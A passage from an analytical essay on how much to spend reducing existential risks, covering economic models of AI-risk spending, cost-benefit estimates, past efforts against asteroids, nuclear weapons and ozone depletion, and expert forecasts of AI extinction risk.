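The part in brackets is the willingness to pay for removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. After allowing for ageing and discounting over the decade, Jones values a remaining life at about 120 years of consumption. In the baseline, willingness to pay is therefore 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6. Multiplying by a ξ*T* of 5 gives 3, so some spending is worthwhile. For an initial risk of 0.1%, willingness to pay is only 0.06 and the product is 0.3, so the best amount to spend is zero. Without the approximation for α*N*, spending becomes worthwhile above an initial risk of about 0.24%.

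A small risk fails this test only if reducing it by a given proportion costs as much as reducing a large risk by the same proportion. If a tenth of a year's GDP could eliminate half of the removable part of the 0.1% risk, the country should spend the same share of the removable risk's value as before, and the test result would match the baseline.

The risk from asteroids is small and was cheap to reduce. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) puts the chance of an asteroid collision fatal to the United States or a large part of it at about 2.4 in a million per year. She guesses that American programmes to find and deflect asteroids have halved this risk, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion. That is about 0.01% of a year's GDP, whereas halving the removable part of the risk from AI takes a whole year's GDP in Jones's baseline.

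Over ten years, the reduction comes to 1.2 in 100,000, which saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation. Each costs roughly $0.75 million to save, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Chevalier takes as Jones's benchmark. On her figures, asteroid defence was well worth its cost, even though the risk over a decade was about one-fortieth of the 0.1% risk for which Jones's model justifies no spending.

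### A problem with the level of spending

The shares of GDP in Jones's table are hard to reconcile with his own value of life. GDP is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs $134,000 per person. This spending lowers the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which at $10 million per life is worth about $33,000, or a quarter of the cost.

The mismatch seems to come from the units. The equation measures the value of a life in years of income but measures spending in ten-year blocks, so it makes safety look ten times as valuable as it should. Jones's opening calculation avoids this problem. It values the removal of a 1% risk at $100,000 per person and spreads the payment over twenty years, which comes to about 5% of GDP a year.

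Dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect in the equation as dividing the risk by ten. After this correction, the 15.8% share applies to an initial risk of 10% instead of 1%, and the 8.3% share to a risk of 5%. The threshold for spending anything rises from about 0.24% to 2.4%, so the best amount to spend at the baseline risk of 1% would be zero. These corrections are calculated from the March 2025 version and do not appear in Jones's paper.

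With the correction, the best share still varies in the same way with the size of the risk and the removable fraction, but the case for spending depends much more on estimates of the risk. Ord's 10% estimate for AI would still justify a very large programme, while a 1% risk would justify one only if spending were more effective than in the baseline.

### What the spending would buy

Jones has no measurements of φ or ξ, so he ran 10 million simulations that drew each parameter at random, with every value in its range equally likely. The removable share ranged from 0 to 100%, and the share of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates ranged from 0 to 99%. The value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years.

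| Assumptions | Average best share of GDP | Simulations with no spending | Simulations with at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0–2%, present people only | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Risk of 0–2%, one future generation also counts | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk of 0–10%, present people only | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Jones still concludes in the published chapter's abstract that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. The simulations use the same equation as the main results, so the problem with units affects their averages too. The 8.1% average is also taken over the shares that would be best if the government knew the parameters in each simulation, so it is not the best share for a government that doesn't know which simulation resembles the real world.

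In conference slides titled *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned the elasticity of 0.01 and asked what investment in AI safety would consist of. During the pandemic, people knew what they were giving up and why it might save lives. Many proposals for making AI safer also affect how fast companies develop it, so it's hard to separate spending on safety from a decision to slow down. Lashkari put all American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, a sixteenth of the spending on reducing AI's risks in Jones's baseline.

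The assumed elasticity also matters more than Jones's rough calculation suggests. In the baseline result, the elasticity is 0.275, about 27 times the 0.01 he used as a cautious illustration. This figure comes from the assumed curve, and nobody has observed an existential risk falling by a quarter of a per cent for each 1% increase in spending.

Jones replies that the conclusion holds under a wide range of assumptions. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said he could not give an exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". He suggested at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. His reply addresses the concern that spending a year's GDP would eliminate 20% of the removable risk instead of 50%, but it is weaker against the concern that the true figure might be 0.1%, because the simulations give only a 1% chance to any value below 1%.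 Low values deserve more weight than that when people don't know even the order of magnitude of a problem's difficulty. None of the simulations allows for spending that increases the risk.

### A programme with an assumed price and effect

Shulman and Thornley do not need a risk curve because they evaluate a specific list of policies for the US government. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, so their figures include many disasters from which humanity would recover. They use Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war to calculate a risk of 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% over a decade if the risk stays constant.

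Their policies include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater, arms-control measures, and research on AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley project a cost below $400 billion over ten years and assume that the policies lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit then follows in four steps:

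1. If a catastrophe kills at least five of the world's nine billion people, a reduction of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

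The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate than 0.1. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

They defend the 0.1-point reduction with a thought experiment about many worlds that match everything we know about ours but differ in the things we are unsure of. They find it plausible that the policies would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of those worlds. This restatement makes the claim easier to judge but adds no evidence about what the policies would do. The reduction looks more demanding as a share of the decade's 1.85% risk. Cutting the risk by 0.1 points would remove 5% of it, and the preferred 0.5 points would remove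 27%.

On the cautious assumptions, the $400 billion programme breaks even if it cuts the risk over the decade by 0.062 percentage points. If the whole risk were smaller than that, even eliminating it would not justify the cost. If the risk were 0.185%, a tenth of their estimate, and the policies still cut it by 5%, the benefit would be about $65 billion and the programme would fail the cost-benefit test.

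The programme costs $400 billion to reduce global catastrophic risk by ten basis points, or $40 billion per basis point. In its itemised estimate, which totals about $320 billion, roughly $300 billion goes to biosecurity and up to $10 billion to AI, although AI accounts for more than half of the assumed baseline risk.

The biosecurity part has a separate justification that relies more on experience and less on guesses about unprecedented events. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe have occurred about once a century. Lowering their annual probability from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biosecurity policies would cost. The size of that reduction is still a judgement.

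### Whether the value of a life applies to extinction

All these calculations assume that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier points out that societies may not be willing to pay on that basis. Americans spent about a tenth as much on asteroid defence, per expected life saved, as the usual figures would justify, even though 60% of respondents to a 2023 survey wanted it to be a top priority for NASA. People may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or they may find very small probabilities hard to judge.

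Road safety also mainly protects the citizens of the country that pays for it, whereas preventing extinction benefits every country, so each can leave the cost to others. Chevalier expects this free-riding to be worse for AI than for asteroids, because countries that keep developing AI while others hold back would also gain economically. Shulman and Thornley see the shared benefit as an opportunity for countries to split the cost. A measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious assumptions, but worthwhile for a group of countries.

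### How much risk to accept for faster growth

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers a planner who can forbid AI from taking over the economy or allow it and accept some chance of immediate human extinction. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without the takeover and might grow by 30% a year with it. The acceptable risk depends mainly on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The results below assume a discount rate of 3%.

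| Relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(Their text gives 0.0028% for the third row, but their table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) They prefer values above 1, in line with most estimates from individual behaviour. At those values, consumption can improve life only up to a limit, so even enormous growth cannot compensate for much risk of losing everything.

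The acceptable risk depends heavily on how close people already are to that limit. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results correspond to people today consuming about 47,000 times that minimum. With a risk aversion of 1.5, people already have 99.5% of the benefit that any amount of consumption could bring. If they consumed only 50 times the minimum, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 9%.

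In a set of slides, Jones (2025) reports a similar pattern, with an acceptable one-time risk of 33% at a risk aversion of 1 but 2% or less at 2 or 3. If AI also halved mortality rates, however, people with a risk aversion of 3 would accept a 25% risk, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. Their results support placing a high value on each percentage point of risk removed, but the levels of risk they calculate as acceptable do not depend on how much safety research reduces risk. A planner who can forbid an AI takeover does not need to know this, because forbidding it removes all of this risk, though it also slows growth. An organisation with $10 million cannot forbid a takeover, so it does need to know how much the research would reduce the risk.

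### When death is already likely

Jones's model and Shulman and Thornley's calculation both assign the same value to each percentage-point reduction in risk, whether from 2% to 1% or from 90% to 89%. Research on individual mortality suggests two reasons why people's willingness to pay for a reduction might depend on the level of danger.

The economists John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser described what they called the dead-anyway effect. People who will probably die have little use for their money, so they give up less by spending it on safety. Let *q* be the probability of death, *u* the value of being alive and *u*′ the value of an extra dollar to a survivor, and suppose that money is worthless to the dead. A small reduction ε in *q* is worth ε × *u*, and each dollar paid for it costs only (1 − *q*) × *u*′ in expectation. The most the person would pay is therefore

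ε × *u* / [(1 − *q*) × *u*′]

The amount a person would pay for a given small reduction in risk is about 11% higher at a risk of 10% than at a negligible risk, twice as high at 50% and ten times as high at 90%. Large payments weaken the effect because they leave the person poorer, which makes each remaining dollar more valuable.

Louis Eeckhoudt and James Hammitt studied the equivalent of background risk for a single person, which has the opposite effect. Suppose a person has an independent probability *b* of dying from another cause, and money is as useful to their heirs as to them. Their willingness to pay to reduce a risk of death then falls by the fraction *b*, so a 50% chance of dying from the other cause halves it. If money is worthless after death, however, the other cause also lowers the value of the money by the fraction *b*, which leaves willingness to pay unchanged.

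Extinction would leave no heirs, which strengthens the dead-anyway effect for money people are saving. But in Jones's model, people pay for safety by consuming less before they know whether the catastrophe will happen. They would have enjoyed that consumption either way, so the dead-anyway effect disappears and the competing-risk effect applies in full. Jones says other existential risks could be included through the discount factor but expects them to make little difference. On Ord's figures, they would lower the value of preventing an AI catastrophe by at most about 7%.

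Both effects change what people would pay for a basis point, but not how many basis points their money buys.

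## What past efforts against global risks achieved

Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, had to assume how much risk a given amount of spending would remove. Past efforts against global dangers might provide measurements to use instead. Governments have searched for dangerous asteroids, dismantled nuclear weapons and phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and there are records of what each effort changed.

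### How asteroid surveys lower the estimated risk

A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit around the Sun comes close to Earth's. Astronomers find these objects by photographing the sky repeatedly and looking for points of light that move against the stars. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), an audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General, describes the next steps. The Minor Planet Center collects observations from all over the world and computes a first orbit for each new object. The Center for Near-Earth Object Studies, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, then refines the orbit and checks for possible collisions with Earth over the next century.

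Nearly every object turns out to be harmless for that period, so fewer unknown objects remain that might hit the Earth. According to the European Space Agency's article *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered*, the largest objects are also the easiest to spot, so astronomers found many of them early. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of asteroids over one kilometre across, which could cause a global catastrophe, and it reached that goal by about 2011. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 known asteroids of this size and estimates that 50 remain, so astronomers have found about 95%. Of the asteroids over 140 metres, which could devastate a region, they have found 11,373, and about 14,000 remain. The share found has risen from 24% in 2014 to 45%.

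The table combines these shares with the average times between impacts from AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016). The share for the largest objects comes from Ord's *The Precipice*.

| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Chance of an impact in an average century | Share found | Chance per century from objects still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 metres | 30,000 years | 1 in 300 | 45% | about 1 in 540 |
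| 1 kilometre | 700,000 years | 1 in 7,000 | 95% | about 1 in 130,000 |
| 10 kilometres | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million | over 99% | below 1 in 100 million |

The last column is calculated assuming that no known object will hit the Earth this century. Only the bottom row describes impacts that would probably cause human extinction. Comets from the outer solar system are a separate problem, because astronomers may discover one only months or a few years before it arrives.

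The estimates can also fall without any new observations. Universe Today's *Good News Everyone! There are Fewer Deadly Undiscovered Asteroids than we Thought* reports that the asteroid researcher Alan Harris found a rounding error in earlier estimates of how many large asteroids remained undiscovered. Correcting it lowered the estimated danger without changing the actual danger.

### What happened with asteroid 2024 YR4

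Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about the size of a 15-storey building, just after Christmas 2024. Its estimated chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 rose to 1% and then peaked at 3.1% in mid-February 2025, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*. Later that month, NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) put the chance at 0.004%.

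The estimated chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth normally rises and then suddenly falls as astronomers refine the asteroid's orbit. If the asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 100 Earth-widths long that includes the Earth, and every position is equally likely, the chance of a collision is 1%. If new observations shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. If later observations shorten the line so that it no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost zero.

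The asteroid still seemed to have a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope observed it twice more, which nearly doubled the length of time over which astronomers had tracked it, and NASA ruled out a lunar impact as well. The asteroid stayed on practically the same path throughout. Astronomers learned more about that path, but they did not remove a 3.1% risk of an impact on Earth.

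The observations would have mattered much more if they had confirmed a collision. Even then, only about six years would have remained to respond to a lunar impact. Astronomers have had less warning of other asteroids. They discovered 2019 OK, which was 60 to 130 metres across, on the day it flew past the Earth, and 2020 LD only after it had passed.

### Detection and deflection

A survey reduces the physical danger only if people can do something about a threatening object. Let *p* be the chance that a large asteroid would hit the Earth this century if nobody intervened, *s* the share of such asteroids that a survey finds, and *d* the chance of deflecting one that is on course to hit. If the survey finds no threat, the estimated risk falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *s*). But the reduction in risk that a government should expect when it decides to pay for the survey is

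*p* × *s* × *d*

Suppose *p* is one in a million and *s* is 95%. If deflection is impossible, a survey that finds nothing still lowers the estimate by 95%, but it has not made anyone safer from extinction. If deflection works half the time, the expected reduction is about 0.475 in a million, and if it always works, 0.95 in a million. (For smaller asteroids, evacuation could save lives without deflection.)

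The evidence for *d* comes mainly from one test. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across, and changed its orbit around a larger asteroid. No one has demonstrated any other method of deflection in space. A one-kilometre asteroid of the same density would have about 240 times the mass of Dimorphos, and a ten-kilometre one about 240,000 times. AI Impacts notes that existing technology may be unable to deflect an object large enough to cause extinction.

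Early warning makes deflection easier. Ignoring orbital motion, changing an object's speed by one centimetre per second shifts its position by about 6,300 kilometres (roughly the Earth's radius) over twenty years, but by only about 315 kilometres over one year. A survey that finds the object decades ahead therefore raises both *d* and *s*.

### What a basis point of asteroid risk cost

By a rough calculation, tracking the large asteroids cost about $100 million and reduced extinction risk by at most one in a million (0.01 basis points), which is at least $10 billion per basis point. This assumes that if humanity found an extinction-sized asteroid on course to hit Earth, it would manage to divert it.

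The policy researcher Jason Matheny (2007) evaluated a larger programme in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*. He supposed that a $20 billion system to detect and deflect asteroids would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction over the century. Since he expected humanity to last 1.6 million years with a population of ten billion, the system would save eight billion life-years at $2.50 each. The United States was then spending about $4 million a year on detection and nothing directly on deflection.

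AI Impacts uses Matheny's figure of 50% effectiveness and assumes a cost of $250 million a year from 2015 to 2100. Its estimate of $58.1 billion per basis point is an annual cost, which comes to about $5 trillion over all 86 years. The table compares the three estimates, and its last column counts only the eight billion people alive today.

| Estimate | Total cost | Extinction risk removed | Cost per basis point | Cost per present life saved |
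|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough figure for the surveys | $100 million | 1 in 1 million | $10 billion | $12,500 |
| Matheny | $20 billion | 1 in 2 million | $4 trillion | $5 million |
| AI Impacts | $21.5 billion | 1 in 2.3 million | $5 trillion | about $6 million |

The costs per basis point differ by a factor of up to 500, mainly because the first row covers only the cost of searching. A society that searches first can put off paying for deflection until it finds a threat, and it almost certainly won't find one. Even if diverting an extinction-sized asteroid cost $1 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of having to do it would add only $1 million to the expected cost. The Matheny and AI Impacts estimates include the cost of defences in every case, even though nothing is coming in the overwhelming majority of them. Searching first works only if there is enough warning to build a defence from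 scratch, and if one can be built at all.

The $100 million figure may also leave out too much. If the surveys and related work cost $3 billion, as Chevalier generously assumed for the American programmes, the same one-in-a-million reduction works out at $300 billion per basis point. But these programmes also protect people from smaller and much more frequent impacts, so only part of their cost should be counted against the reduction in extinction risk.

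The cost per life saved depends even more on which people are counted. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, argues that the best way to do good is usually to improve the far future, and it uses asteroid detection as an example. Its main estimate is that 10^24 people are still to come, and its most restrictive is 10^14. The paper does not give the resulting costs per life, but with the rough figures for the surveys, they come to a ten-billionth of a dollar for the main estimate and $1 for the most restrictive. If only people alive today are counted, the cost is $12,500 per life, and the surveys would do somewhat worse than the best malaria charities, which save a life for several thousand dollars. All three costs per life correspond to the same $10 billion per basis point.

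### The asteroids that remain

NASA's next asteroid telescope illustrates how reducing a risk gets more expensive once the cheapest work is done. Near-Earth Object Surveyor will search from space in infrared light, which reveals dark asteroids by their heat and gives a better measure of their size. Congress had asked NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects over 140 metres across by 2020, but NASA had found fewer than half by then. The new telescope should find two thirds of the potentially hazardous ones within five years of launch, and the goal is 90% within twelve years.

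Funding constraints raised the telescope's baseline cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed its projected launch from 2026 to 2028. In May 2026, NASA (2026) reported that engineers were assembling and testing the telescope for a launch no earlier than September 2027. The US Government Accountability Office's annual review, *NASA* (2026), found the project within its cost and schedule limits but short of reserves. The project had trouble with its detectors and a test facility, and it might need three observations of each object instead of two to track orbits well enough.

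If the telescope eliminated all of the one-in-a-million existential risk that Ord attributes to asteroids and comets, it would cost $160 billion per basis point, sixteen times the rough figure for the earlier surveys. It will eliminate far less, since astronomers have already found almost all the largest asteroids. The case for building it is that it would find smaller ones, which could destroy a city or a region. New discoveries also need follow-up observations. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) describes an analysis of a ten-metre asteroid on the same path as 2024 YR4. The Webb telescope could have ruled out an Earth impact before the asteroid faded from view, but ground-based telescopes could not.

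### Warheads, uranium and nuclear tests

Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 this century, a thousand times his figure for asteroids and comets. Governments have also spent far more on reducing it. In 1991 the US Congress created the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, often called Nunn–Lugar after the senators who proposed it, to help the states of the collapsing Soviet Union secure and dismantle their weapons. The programme cost around $400 million a year for much of its history.

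The programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 strategic nuclear warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all the nuclear weapons on their territory to Russia. In 1994 an American team also flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about twenty bombs, out of a factory in Kazakhstan. These changes are well documented, and inspectors could check many of them directly.

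In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and none of them has tested there since. Bomb tests had nearly doubled the amount of radioactive carbon in the northern hemisphere's air, and the amount began to fall soon after the treaty. But the superpowers kept testing underground, where they carried out most of their tests, and kept developing new weapons.

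### Why the effect on nuclear risk is unknown

Counts of warheads and tests are intermediate outcomes, and changing them could lower the risk of an existential catastrophe in some ways and raise it in others. Securing uranium makes it harder for terrorists to build a bomb, but a terrorist bomb is far less likely to destroy civilisation than a war between great powers. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. If a few thousand are enough to cause a global famine, most of that reduction may have done little to limit the worst case, though it might still have made an accidental detonation less likely.

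People can even disagree about whether an effort reduced or increased risk. Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads. In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993), the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep a nuclear force to deter Russia. His argument looked stronger after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, which Ord thought had raised nuclear risk. However, Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine would have had to seize the weapons, perhaps provoking a crisis or a war in the 1990s. Nobody knows what would have happened if Ukraine had kept them, or how many of the warheads Russia would have retired anyway when it was short of money and bound by other treaties.

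The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence that efforts to prevent it worked. Suppose a programme either halves the annual risk of nuclear war or has no effect. The table shows how well thirty years without nuclear war would distinguish between these possibilities, and how many such years it would take for the evidence to favour the first by 20 to 1.

| Annual risk without the programme | Chance of 30 peaceful years if it did nothing | Chance if it halved the risk | Peaceful years needed for 20-to-1 evidence |
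|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 86% | about 600 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 98.5% | about 6,000 |

If the annual risk of war is 1%, thirty years of peace are only 1.16 times as likely after a successful effort to reduce that risk as after a failed one. If the annual risk is 0.1%, they are less than 1.02 times as likely. Success is even harder to judge for extinction risks, because nobody would be left to record a failure.

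This puts almost no limit on estimates of the programme's leverage. Suppose it spent $10 billion in total. If it removed one basis point of existential risk, its cost per basis point matched the rough figure for asteroid surveys. If it removed only a hundredth of a basis point, its cost per basis point was a hundred times higher. The number of dismantled missiles would be the same in both cases, so counting them does not show how much the risk fell.

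### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer, in the upper atmosphere, blocks most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could rise into this layer and destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited production of these chemicals, and later amendments turned the limits into a near-total phase-out. Countries have since eliminated about 99% of the production and use of the chemicals the protocol controls.

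Scientists can measure the danger from ozone depletion directly by tracking the chemicals that cause it, the ozone itself and the ultraviolet light that reaches the ground. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), the atmospheric scientist Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which production of these chemicals grew by 3% a year. Two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. With regulation in place, the World Meteorological Organization expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica (*Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2022).

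The 3% growth rate is an assumption, and some countries had already restricted CFCs in spray cans before the treaty. Even with slower growth, CFCs would have accumulated because they stay in the air for decades. The evidence that the treaty averted a large global harm is therefore much stronger than any evidence about nuclear war. There is no comparable evidence that ozone loss would have caused extinction or a permanent collapse, so the size of the treaty's effect on existential risk is unknown and may be very small.

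Several conditions made the treaty easier to agree and enforce:

- Scientists could identify the chemicals responsible and explain how they destroyed ozone.
- A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and substitutes became available at a modest cost.
- Large countries gained from acting even if others did not. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites American estimates from the 1980s that acting alone would bring the United States more than $1.3 trillion in benefits for a cost of $21 billion.
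- The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.
- Scientists could detect violations from the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, which other researchers traced largely to eastern China. Emissions fell sharply soon afterwards.

Many of the substitutes adopted because of the treaty were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended it again to phase those down.

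Efforts to prevent an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe lack several of these advantages. The same research can be both useful and dangerous, violations are easier to hide, and a country that holds back may lose economic or military power. These differences are a reason to be cautious about using the treaty as a precedent, but they do not prove that agreements on these risks would fail.

### Why the best measurements concern small risks

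Asteroid risk is small and well measured, and the two facts are related. Scientists can estimate how often asteroids strike from billions of years of craters and from telescope counts of the objects still in orbit. Humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction per century, humanity would have had only about a 5% chance of surviving this long. A natural hazard with a long record is therefore likely to be a small risk. The largest risks in Ord's table come from technologies too new to have such a record. A funder who insisted on measured frequencies would therefore fund work mostly on small risks, which limits how much that work could achieve.

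For the large risks, organisations can count intermediate outcomes such as vaccines developed, laboratories inspected or AI systems tested. Estimating how much these change existential risk requires a model of how the catastrophe would happen. The asteroid estimate also needs a model, but it depends mainly on orbits, which astronomers can check against new observations.

To match the asteroid surveys for the same $100 million, work on AI would only have to lower Ord's 10% risk to 9.9999%. No record of outcomes could show whether such a small change had occurred. A lack of measured success is therefore weak evidence against work on AI, but the success of the asteroid surveys is not evidence that work on AI is effective.

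Three cases also cannot show whether larger risks are harder to reduce by a given fraction. Only the asteroid surveys have a rough figure for the existential risk removed, and one figure is not enough to establish a trend or to test Kwa's claim that the tractability of most problems falls within a hundredfold range. The three cases are not a random sample either, because people remember and study efforts that produced results. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, did not stop the Soviet Union, which signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people.

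## What expert surveys and forecasts say about risks and remedies

Nobody can measure the largest existential risks from past frequencies, so most published figures for them are judgements. Ord's estimates are one person's judgements, while surveys and forecasting tournaments collect judgements from many people, so they show how far people disagree. Most of these studies estimate how large a risk is, and only a few estimate how much a remedy would reduce it.

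### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts). *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that they worked through four stages over four months. The organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

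Participants forecast catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as the population falling below 5,000. Neither definition covers a dystopia that billions of people survive, so the extinction forecasts cover only part of existential risk.

The organisers hoped the two groups would persuade each other. Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*, a blog post on the results, reports that they did not. The table gives each group's median forecast of human extinction caused by AI, and the ceilings and ratios are calculated from these forecasts.

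| Extinction from AI by | Superforecasters | Experts on AI | Ceilings in basis points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.01 and 2 | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 3 and 110 | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 38 and 300 | 8 |

The value of any fixed relative reduction differs by the same ratio. Suppose $10 million cuts the risk up to 2100 by one part in a thousand. That removes 0.3 basis points of risk on the experts' figure, at $33 million per basis point, and 0.038 on the superforecasters' figure, at about $260 million per basis point. If the project can only affect what happens before 2050, the two estimates of its leverage differ 37-fold instead of eightfold.

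This comparison assumes that both groups would expect the same relative cut in risk, which they might not. One forecaster may think the risk is low because governments will respond strongly to early warnings. A new organisation would then be adding to a large effort, so its relative cut would probably be smaller too. Another may think the risk is low because dangerous AI is many decades away, which would give researchers more time to prepare but could also make today's work obsolete by then.

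The superforecasters' medians for other dangers up to 2100 also change the ranking of risks. (The figures for pathogens come from a follow-up survey of the participants.)

| Danger | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |

On the superforecasters' figures, nuclear war is the most likely of the three dangers to cause a catastrophe, and AI is the most likely to cause extinction. The ceiling on reducing extinction risk is about five times as high for AI as for nuclear war, compared with a hundred times on Ord's figures. A fivefold difference is small enough for tractability or neglect to reverse. But the superforecasters put the risk from AI at 38 times the risk from engineered pathogens, while Ord put it at only three times. Replacing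 his estimates with theirs therefore changes the relative sizes of the ceilings as well as lowering them.

### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 round, 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues took part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces one of the questions, which asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question is broader than the tournament's because it also covers outcomes in which people survive in large numbers but lose control of their future.

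AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of recipients replied. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. The median answer to the same general question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

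The median doubled between the two rounds, while the mean rose by only about 13%. People often answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a modest shift in opinion can change the median a lot. Someone who trusts every respondent equally should use the mean to value an intervention that cuts the risk by a fixed proportion, because the expected reduction is that proportion multiplied by the average risk. On that basis, the new survey raises the value of work on AI by about 13%.

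The researchers disagree with each other more than the tournament's two groups did. A quarter of them put the risk at 1% or lower and a quarter at 25% or higher, according to Richard Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* Cutting the risk by one part in a thousand would lower it by 0.1 basis points if it is 1% and by 2.5 basis points if it is 25%. Hanania concludes that the field is too divided to give outsiders a consensus to rely on.

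Critics have also questioned what the surveys measure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised headlines about the 2023 survey that announced a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Others object that people who publish machine learning research have no special knowledge of how civilisations end. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* on the method that people underrate the survey's reliability because of misunderstandings. Response rates in 2023 were similar across most of the groups its researchers could compare, which is some evidence that worried people were not much more likely to take part.

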